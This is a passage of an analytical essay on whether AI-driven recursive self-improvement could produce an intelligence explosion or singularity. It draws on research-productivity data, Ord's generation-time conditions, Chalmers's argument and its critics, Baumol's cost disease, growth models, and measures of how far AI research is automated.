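The best-known evidence on *β* comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). They divided each field's growth rate by its research effort to get its research productivity, and found it falling almost everywhere they looked. It fell by about 7% a year for computer chips, about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of a sample of US companies. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

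Doubling the density of chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, a figure people often cite as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But density rose about 3 million-fold over the same period, or between 21 and 22 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before.

Whether that is a lot depends on where the effort comes from. If AI systems do the research, and the amount they can do doubles whenever the technology does, then progress accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice the effort of the last. At exactly twice the effort, growth is exponential. The table compares fields on this basis. Its last column gives the returns ratio, which is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort (*λ*/*β* in Jones's model).

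| Field | Effort each doubling needs, relative to the last | Returns ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 1.14 times | 5.2 |
| Three subfields of AI research | 1.4 to 1.8 times | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| AI efficiency, newer estimate | 1.9 times | 1.07 |
| Whole economy | 9 times | 0.3 |

The chip industry could in principle have sustained an explosion if chips had done the research, although it would also have needed new factories at the same pace. The economy as a whole is far below the threshold for sustaining one. Domains can therefore behave very differently under automation, which matters because the definition covers all of them.

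The first AI row shows the estimates by Ho and Whitfill that Chan and colleagues cite. The *r* in their paper is this returns ratio, not the exponent in the feedback equation. Chan and colleagues also write that an automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

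Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the newer estimate. It divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work it does per unit of computing power. An explosion needs a returns ratio above 1 for both. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks that still required people would limit progress. If it only became more capable, a fixed stock of computers would have to cover more and more tasks.

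In Tadepalli's central estimate, capability passes comfortably with a ratio of 3.45, but efficiency barely passes at 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. The result depended heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, and existing sources differ tenfold on that rate. The share of simulations with an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

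A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow progress. These odds leave it out because Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs the automated researchers. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if extra researchers are a poor substitute for experiments and the stock of computers is fixed, software progress explodes only if *β* is below 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. If researchers are a good substitute, the condition is again that *λ* exceeds *β*. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this point mixed, partly because nobody knows how much small experiments reveal about the largest AI systems.

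### Solomonoff's example

The simplest example of feedback strong enough to reach infinity is an argument Hutter repeats, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once AI does the research, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The speed after *t* years is 4/(4 − *t*), which is 1 at the start, 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. This follows the feedback equation with *r* equal to 2, because doubling the speed doubles both the amount being improved and the rate of improvement.

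This version is Yudkowsky's, from 1996. Solomonoff's original, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was more cautious. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that people had to buy the machines that joined the research community, so the date of infinity depended on spending. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, infinity came after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5.

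Yudkowsky's version assumes that every doubling takes two years of work. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 14% more work than the last, as Bloom and colleagues measured in the chip industry. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, for a total of about 4.7 years. Growth would reach infinity only eight months later than in Yudkowsky's version. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, every doubling would take two years and growth would be only exponential.

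Like Ord, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down. He instead expected a scientific community 100 times as large as the human one.

### If every turn of the loop takes time

In the feedback equation, improvement is continuous, so every tiny gain instantly makes the researchers more productive. In practice, someone has to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord's paper, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, examines how this delay affects the mathematics. He uses the term "generation time" for the length of one turn of the loop.

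Suppose each turn takes a year and raises capability from *A* to *A* + *A*<sup>2</sup>. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at any date, because only finitely many turns fit before then and each adds a finite amount. The continuous version of the same rule, *dA*/*dt* = *A*<sup>2</sup>, reaches infinity after one year, when the version with turns has only reached 2.

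Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. *T*<sub>*n*</sub> is the time that the *n*th turn takes, and Δ*A*<sub>*n*</sub> is the capability it adds.

- **The Zeno condition:** the times of all the turns add up to a finite number, or Σ*T*<sub>*n*</sub> < ∞. Infinitely many turns then fit into a finite period.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the gains add up to more than any finite number, or ΣΔ*A*<sub>*n*</sub> = ∞.

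Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the turns take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if capability grows enormously with each turn. If they take 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year, ⅛ year and so on, the total is two years. Capability becomes infinite within those two years even if the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, because their sum still grows without limit.

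Any minimum generation time, however short, breaks the Zeno condition. In Solomonoff's example, suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. After four years, when the original example reaches infinity, computing speed is 64 times its starting level. A year later it is about 260,000 times the starting level, and it continues to grow exponentially.

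Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Fast loops, such as rewriting the software around an AI model, can take seconds, but they change only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. Chan and colleagues add that developers might shorten the loop by repeatedly improving a single model instead of training a new one each time, though no one knows how far this could go.

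For the explosion that Ord sketches, in which each turn improves capability by a constant percentage, the table shows what sets the pace in each phase:

| Phase | What sets the pace | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | The speed at which people work | Constant |
| Growing automation | AI shortens each turn of the loop | Rising |
| Full automation | The minimum generation time | Constant and much higher |
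| Saturation | A limit on capability | Falling towards zero |

Under the all-domains definition, only the third phase could be a singularity, and only if every domain went through it. The human phase isn't automated, most of the second phase isn't either, and progress stagnates in the fourth.

The third phase also depends on each turn adding a constant percentage. If each turn added a constant amount instead, growth would become linear once the generation time stopped falling. The minimum generation time rules out infinity, but growth could still be either exponential or linear.

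### Chalmers's argument

The best-known philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion asks what each turn of the loop would add. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, refined Good's reasoning into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

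Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities. Chalmers used "soon" to mean within a few decades.

He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to copy it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. For the second, he pointed out that people can usually improve a computer program soon after writing it. For the third, he used Good's argument that better machines can design better machines.

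Good's argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it must design a system at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers thought the thesis had to hold only until systems reached superintelligence. If that meant a 100-fold increase, 49 successive gains of 10% would be enough.

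Chalmers also restated the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. This version applies to any ability that helps create systems with more of it, such as programming. Other abilities then increase only if they are correlated with that one. He thought the correlation was more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. Progress in some domains could therefore lag behind an explosion in programming ability.

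A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument for an intelligence explosion by suggesting that a "superteacher", better than every existing teacher, could train even better teachers and so start a "teaching explosion". Chalmers, who tells the story in *The Singularity: A Reply*, thought it far from clear that the proportionality thesis applied to teaching, because the limits of the brain might produce diminishing returns. The parody shows that Good's reasoning can't establish an explosion without evidence about the activity it is applied to.

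### Thorstad's and Walsh's objections

Chalmers himself raised the possibility that the proportionality thesis would fail if a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21%, however many generations followed.

Walsh makes the same point with an AI system that improves itself infinitely many times, each time by half as much as before. He says it would never more than double its intelligence. This is true if the first improvement is 50%, since the total is twice the first gain. In Ord's terms, the system fails the boundlessness condition. But shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do. Walsh's objection therefore needs evidence about how fast the gains shrink.

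In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to Chalmers's evidence for the thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer, and that Turing's machines arguably had no design ability at all. These criticisms are convincing, because one early success can't show that returns will hold up over dozens of generations.

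Thorstad also gives five general reasons for doubt. He thinks that claims of such extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence, that ideas get harder to find, that one bottleneck can slow a whole process, that physical constraints end most rapid growth, and that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power.

Thorstad's argument that ideas run out does not by itself show that progress will fade. Ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, so replacing human researchers with AI can't prevent it, but the feedback model already includes this effect as *β*. Progress fades only if the difficulty grows faster than the automated workforce can offset it. The difficulty grew much more slowly than that in the chip industry, and estimates for AI research are close to the threshold.

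Thorstad cites a study which found that exponential increases in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But the study measured chess and Go performance in Elo ratings, and linear growth in an Elo rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad's other example is harder to dismiss. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold in 50 years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

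Walsh's favourite objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. Learning to recognise speech doesn't teach a system to build better learning algorithms. He noted in 2016 that people had made all the improvements to deep learning, but this is no longer true. Ord mentions AI systems that have found better ways to train neural networks and to multiply matrices, and Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026. Walsh's distinction is still valid, but AI now has some of both abilities.

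### Replies to the objections

Chalmers answered an earlier version of Walsh's argument in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that ever smaller improvements could approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so smaller improvements didn't count as new generations. His reply corrects McDermott's reading but doesn't show that such generations will exist. Chalmers accepted that the real question was whether the proportionality thesis was true, and said he had no conclusive argument for it.

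He added that more intelligent systems would probably invent new methods instead of exhausting a single one, so they could leap to better designs that small improvements would never reach. Even if intelligence stopped rising, he thought speed and numbers might be enough. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in years would, in his view, be far beyond us even if none of its individual thoughts were.

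The reply about speed and numbers is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis. But it supports only a large, one-time gain. A billion fast researchers would still face harder and harder problems, and once they could no longer become faster or more numerous, their progress would slow.

### New technologies in place of old ones

Kurzweil argues that progress can continue despite diminishing returns because a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. Each technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. Successive S-curves can together form a rough exponential.

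When individual technologies level off, progress can continue without stagnating only if new ones keep arriving on time. Suppose that each one improves performance 100-fold before it levels off. If a successor arrives every 10 years, performance grows by an average of 58% a year. If the next successor takes 20 years and the one after that takes 40, average growth falls to 26% and then to 12%.

Economic history gives Kurzweil some support. Hutter cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The economy grew much faster after each change in how people produced things.

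Bloom and colleagues tested a version of Kurzweil's answer. They asked whether new product lines could keep research productivity constant across the economy even if it fell within every line, as when electric power followed steam. Research productivity across the whole US economy fell 41-fold, which counts against this idea. New technologies kept arriving, but only because far more people were looking for them.

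Automated researchers might supply that extra effort, so the fall doesn't refute Kurzweil's forecast. But it does show that new technologies don't succeed old ones automatically. Solomonoff was more open about this in 1985, noting that computing had kept improving only because transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

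### Never, or not yet

New technologies can't get around the laws of physics, so "never stagnates" can't be literally true of every domain. For example, by Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, a kilogram of any material contains about 25 trillion watt-hours, and no battery can store more than that. Starting from the battery that stores 240 watt-hours per kilogram, energy density would reach this limit in about 2,550 years at 1% growth a year, or about 270 years at 10%. Chemistry sets far lower limits.

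Expanding into space wouldn't help for long. A civilisation that spread in all directions at a constant speed could reach resources in proportion to the cube of the time since it set out. Its resources would grow by less than 1% a year after about 300 years, and by less than 0.1% after 3,000. Ord notes that even a superintelligence with the best possible algorithms would face this cubic growth beyond the solar system.

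Some measures have no physical maximum, such as the number of tasks a system completes per failure. But the definition requires continued progress in every domain, including those with physical limits, such as batteries. One such domain is enough to make the literal condition false.

Progress could continue without stagnating before a stated level or date. Chalmers's argument sets such a level, since it needs returns to hold up only until superintelligence. Chalmers and Hutter accept that physics probably rules out infinite growth, but they think the limits are so far beyond present-day computers that an explosion could still transform the world before reaching them.

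Requiring growth until a set date is simpler, but the target can be impossible for fields already near their limits. Growth of 5% a year until 2100 would be a 37-fold gain, and chemistry may not allow a battery to store 37 times as much energy per kilogram. Requiring growth until a set level can take such limits into account. If the energy a battery stores per kilogram had to grow by at least 5% a year until it reached three times today's level, it would have to get there within 23 years, and could then stop growing without counting as stagnant.

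## Does one slow domain hold back all the others?

Under the all-domains definition, a single stagnant field rules out a singularity. Whether that requirement is sensible depends on how well fast domains can make up for slow ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which people use two things when their relative price changes by 1%. It is close to zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless on their own, and very high for two brands of petrol. When *σ* is below 1, more of one thing makes up poorly for less of the other.

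### A thousandfold improvement in one domain

Suppose that total output *Y* depends on two equally weighted domains, *x* and *y*, which both start at 1. The standard formula for combining them is

*Y* = (½*x*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*y*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

If both domains double, *Y* doubles. Now let *x* improve a thousandfold while *y* stays at 1.

| Elasticity | Working | Total output |
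|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | *ρ* = −1, so *Y* = 1/(½ × 1/1,000 + ½) = 1/0.5005 | About 2 |
| 1 | The formula becomes *Y* = √(*xy*) = √1,000 | About 32 |
| 2 | *ρ* = ½, so *Y* = (½ × √1,000 + ½)² = 16.3² | About 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite improvement in *x* would only double output, because the term 1/*x* would vanish and leave 1/½. For every elasticity below 1, output can grow by at most a factor of 2<sup>*σ*/(1 − *σ*)</sup>. This ceiling rises steeply with elasticity, from 1.26 at 0.25 to 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9.

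If the elasticity of substitution is infinite, *Y* is the simple average of the two domains, 500.5. If it is zero, *Y* is the lower of the two, 1. Judging progress by a simple average therefore means treating domains as perfect substitutes, while the definition's requirement of progress in "every" domain means treating them as perfect complements, like left and right shoes.

### Baumol's cost disease

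In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, such as many services, expand. As food gets cheaper, people eat only a little more and spend the savings on other things, including haircuts. A haircut takes as long as ever, but hairdressers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so haircuts become relatively expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

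The same thing happens in the two-domain example, where spending is split evenly at first. After the thousandfold improvement, the fast domain receives 0.1% of spending if the elasticity is 0.5, 50% if it is 1, and 97% if it is 2.

Total output grows at approximately the average of the domains' growth rates, weighted by these shares of spending. The next table shows its growth when one domain improves by 30% a year and the other by 1%.

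| Years since the start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 14.6% | 23.3% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 14.6% | 27.7% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 14.6% | 29.3% |

If the elasticity is below 1, the slowest domain sets long-run growth. This justifies the "every domain" condition, because total output can then stay above a floor forever only if every contributing domain does. If the elasticity is above 1, the fastest domain sets long-run growth, and the condition is stricter than explosive growth requires, since explosive growth in one domain could make total output grow explosively even if no other domain grew.

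This rationale applies to the long run, though, and a small domain can take a long time to matter. Suppose that the elasticity is 0.5, that a stagnant domain starts with 1% of spending, and that everything else improves by 30% a year. Total output still grows about 12-fold in ten years, compared with 14-fold if nothing were stagnant. The stagnant domain takes half of all spending only after about 17 years, by which time growth has fallen to 13% a year. Total output can never exceed 100 times its starting level. The case for requiring progress in every domain is therefore much weaker if the definition covers only the next ten years.

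Some domains also contribute little to the others. Mechanical hair removal was among the slowest-improving technologies in the patent-based estimates by Singh and colleagues, but the rest of the economy could keep improving without better razors.

In the example, the fast domain still improves a thousandfold, but the slow one limits how much that improvement is worth. A slow domain holds back progress in another domain only if research there depends on it, as AI research depends on chips.

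### Two kinds of growth explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, is the most influential application of Baumol's idea to AI. In its model, the economy consists of many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, and people do each task until machines can. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks that machines do approaches 100%, but growth settles at about 2% a year. Workers still receive about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. An economy could therefore come very close to full automation without a growth explosion.

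Aghion and colleagues then ask what would cause a growth explosion, and distinguish two types. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, so growth is super-exponential without a finite-time singularity. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a finite-time singularity. They think Kurzweil was predicting Type I and Vinge Type II.

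| What machines do | Elasticity between tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All production of goods, while technology keeps improving | Any | Type I |
| All research, if existing ideas help enough in finding new ones | Any | Type II |
| A large enough part of production and research | Exactly 1 | Type II |
| Only part of production and research | Below 1 | No explosion |

The first case works because output is then technology multiplied by the stock of machines, and people can always build more machines. If machines don't wear out, output grows at a rate of *g* + *sA*, where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, and *A* is the level of technology. If *g* is 2% and *sA* starts at 5%, the economy grows by 7% a year at first, by 12% after 35 years and by 22% after 70.

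In the third case, if existing ideas make new ones easier to find, machines might need to do only half of the tasks in production and half of those in research. With the previous section's values for the whole US economy, a *λ* of 0.75 and a *β* of 2.4, they would need to do about 76% of each. At any elasticity below 1, they would need to do every task in both.

Even full automation might not be enough. The difficulty of finding new ideas may rise too quickly, as the previous section explained, and Aghion and colleagues point out that natural laws may also limit how much an essential input can improve. Computers have become more than 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, partly because thermodynamics limits how much heat they can turn into work. Economic growth has not accelerated over that period.

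The computing example is good evidence that one domain can explode without the whole economy doing so. But people were still doing most of the work that computers could not do, and a superintelligence might do that work or find ways to speed it up. In the model, a superintelligence confined to cognitive tasks has only a modest direct effect on output if physical tasks are essential. If it also speeds up invention for physical tasks, output can still explode unless a physical limit prevents it.

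Growth can also fade because machines become too fast. Suppose that machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second. If machines become so fast that each innovation is obsolete almost at once, nobody can profit from doing the human step, so people stop doing it.

### How low is the elasticity?

Economists mostly estimate the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or between labour and machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 and estimates the sources of past US growth. It finds that machines' productivity at the tasks they do has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even though the machines themselves kept improving. Most growth came from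 using machines for more tasks, as one would expect if the remaining human tasks were holding back output. The exact figure is uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

In their projections, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues historical patterns. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last of the human tasks.

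*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between machines and labour in the United States. All of these are below 1, so output in the two-domain example has a ceiling, but that ceiling is 1.8 times the starting level at 0.45 and about 100 times at 0.87. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 for the elasticity between tasks and notes that published estimates run from below 1 to above it.

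Applying these numbers to the domains in the definition is an analogy, because none of them measures how well progress in batteries makes up for a lack of progress in medicine. The analogy is plausible for broad domains such as energy, food and health, since people need all of them, but weaker for narrow domains, which often compete to do the same job.

### Will growth reach double digits?

This question became a public dispute in 2026 because people at AI companies were predicting economic growth far above historical rates. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and his colleague Sholto Douglas has told people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

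In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that economic growth above 10% is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that it isn't a forecast. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and their doubt is about how those capabilities become economic output. They recommend asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6% a year.

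In their view, double-digit growth needs five things to happen together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

Baumol's cost disease bears on the second condition. If people spend what they save through automation on scarce land, personal services or anything else that still needs human work, the automated sectors shrink as a share of the economy just as they become far more productive.

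Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet tests only part of their position, because growth of 12% in 2032 would contradict their view and they would still win.

The economist John Quiggin (2026) applies the argument to AI spending in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He asks whether the elasticity of demand for computation is below, above or close to 1. This elasticity is the percentage increase in the computation people buy when its price falls by 1%. Suppose the price falls 13-fold, as the price of a fixed AI test score does in a year according to Roodman and Bye. At an elasticity of 0.5, people use 3.6 times as much computation and spending falls by 72%. At 1, spending doesn't change. At 2, use rises 169-fold and spending rises 13-fold.

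Quiggin says this elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, which is why computing's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, he expects it to transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave many others unchanged, and most of the money invested in data centres to be lost. He currently finds the second outcome slightly more plausible, but says no one can tell for sure. Shares of spending also matter in the tests that the economist William Nordhaus proposed for an approaching singularity.

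Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005. The book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, as long as in his great-grandfather's day, although he could have downloaded many other books in minutes. He wrote that advocates of the singularity reply that slow transport won't matter once people can transmit their minds at the speed of light and assemble goods where they need them. In economic terms, they are claiming that computing will become a very good substitute for transport. If they are right, the elasticity of substitution between domains could rise as technology advances, and past estimates of it would be a poor guide.

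### The case for explosive growth

Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, modelled three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030. They did not assign probabilities to them.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Growth in the year to 2030 | Share of the economy's work AI performs or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 2.4% | 4% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 5.4% | 12% |
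| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 15.4% | 30% |

In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity wherever people use it, and 90% of that use replaces workers instead of helping them. The 15.4% growth rate is logarithmic, equivalent to an ordinary annual rate of 16.6%, so Moll and Imas would lose their bet. Cost disease still occurs. Pay for knowledge workers ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in occupations that AI doesn't affect directly is 34% higher because their work has become the scarce input.

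The economy can grow this fast even though the elasticity between tasks is only 0.5, because a low elasticity limits how far output can eventually rise, not how quickly it gets there. In this scenario, output rises by about a third in total, which is well below any ceiling, and most of that gain comes in the last few years before 2030. Double-digit growth is therefore compatible with slow domains, though the scenario doesn't show that such growth could last.

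The model may also understate the long-run possibilities. It omits rapid advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce either of the explosions that Aghion and colleagues describe. Anthropic's guide to the scenarios for general readers, *What will our economic future look like?*, reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, and that more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

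Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% is close to the substantial scenario, so their disagreement with people who expect the extreme one is mostly about how quickly businesses will hand work over to AI. The research is also less independent than it looks from the number of papers, because Charles Jones co-wrote the original model of growth explosions, the study of past automation and the Anthropic scenarios, and all three rely on an elasticity below 1.

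Erdil and Besiroglu make the fuller case for explosive growth, which they define as at least 30% a year. They thought there was about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century. Their main argument is that if AI can do all human work, an economy can build more workers as well as more machines. Growth then explodes if doubling both, with no new ideas, raises output by at least 60%. This holds even if ideas get harder to find as quickly as they have in the US economy. The previous section's returns ratio of 0.3 for the whole economy was too low for ideas alone to sustain an explosion, but here reinvestment in workers and machines makes up the shortfall.

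A second argument doesn't depend on new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing power to replace one worker might cost $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved and reinvested 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year. If this is right, the last of Moll and Imas's five conditions, explosive technological progress, isn't strictly necessary. But the estimate depends on how much computation a human brain performs. If it performs ten times as much as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The price of computing hardware was then halving every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

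Their third argument is about tasks that machines never take over. Suppose that people must still do 10% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. If machines can do unlimited amounts of the other 90%, output rises tenfold. The workers this frees can move to the remaining tasks, which then have ten times as many workers each. Output rises tenfold again, for a total gain of 100-fold. Even if tasks could not replace each other at all, moving the workers would still raise output tenfold.

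This is the best reply to the claim that a few human tasks would make AI economically unimportant. But it assumes that machine labour is almost unlimited and that former accountants can do whatever work is left. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The gain also happens only once. It would have to arrive within about 18 years for growth to average 30% a year. Growth would then slow again unless the remaining tasks improved too.

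### Bottlenecks in software and science

Programming is a useful test because AI has changed it quickly and programmers record each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

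| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work, such as reviewing code and preparing releases, and estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. In the two-domain example, that elasticity would cap the total gain at 26%, however productive AI became.

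Users may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps has risen in several app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces the researchers examined. A growing share of new apps have almost no users. The data can't show whether this is because the extra apps aren't very good or because people need time to discover them.

The study can't measure software quality directly and leaves out most of what companies write for internal use. A low elasticity shows that people are still essential to the process with the tools it describes, but those tools are still developing. If AI becomes good enough at reviewing code and managing releases, the human stages that now limit output could disappear, as earlier ones did when agents took over from autocomplete.

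Science may be developing a similar bottleneck in validating new ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) suggests that AI agents may soon transform research as they have transformed coding, by proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. It calls how to validate all these ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and argues that peer review will need new approaches to cope.

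A backlog of untested ideas can grow even while science speeds up. If a laboratory used to propose and test 10 hypotheses a month, and now proposes 30 and tests 15, it tests 50% more than before. Its backlog still grows by 15 a month. But proposing 60 a month would not help it test more than 15.

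## When does progress count as automated?

In the programming study by Demirer and colleagues, AI tools greatly increased the amount of code, but people still reviewed it and prepared the releases. Whether this counts as automated programming depends on the meaning of "automated", which people use in at least four ways.

| Meaning | What has to be true | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Task share | AI does most of the tasks | Log who or what does each task |
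| Speed-up | People get through research faster with AI | Compare the pace with and without AI |
| Independence | Research would continue at its pace without people's work | Take the people away and wait |
| Goal choice | People no longer choose the goals | Look at who sets them |

Under the all-domains definition, progress counts as automated only if it doesn't depend on people. Automating most of the tasks isn't enough, because the rest may be essential. Progress doesn't have to speed up, so steady automated progress of 2% a year meets the definition.

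Progress can be automated even if people still choose the goals. For example, a government could order a malaria vaccine and leave everything else to machines. The boundary between choosing goals and doing research is blurry, though. Deciding which disease to cure is a funder's job, but deciding which protein to target is research, and if people still do that, the field isn't automated. If AI chose every experiment but human technicians carried them out by hand, people would have lost control of the goals, but research would still stop without them.

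Independence is the hardest of the four to observe because it concerns what would happen without human researchers, and nobody has created that situation. A company can log tasks, compare this year's pace with last year's, and see who approves its research plans, but it is unlikely to stop all its researchers from working for a year to test independence. A short absence would prove little, since experiments that people had already queued would keep running for a while.

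The share of tasks done by AI is easy to count but hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated its model Claude as leading about a quarter of the company's internal AI research and development work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. If an agent's workday counts the same as a person's, agents do about 76% of the work.

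A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls such fractions relatively useless because a company does different work once it has AI. An agent that runs 50 extra tests, which nobody would have paid a person to run, raises AI's share of the work without reducing anyone's workload. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. It treats the share of tasks automated and the amount AI helps researchers on each task as two separate trends.

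The industry's term, "recursive self-improvement", doesn't distinguish partial from full automation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it.

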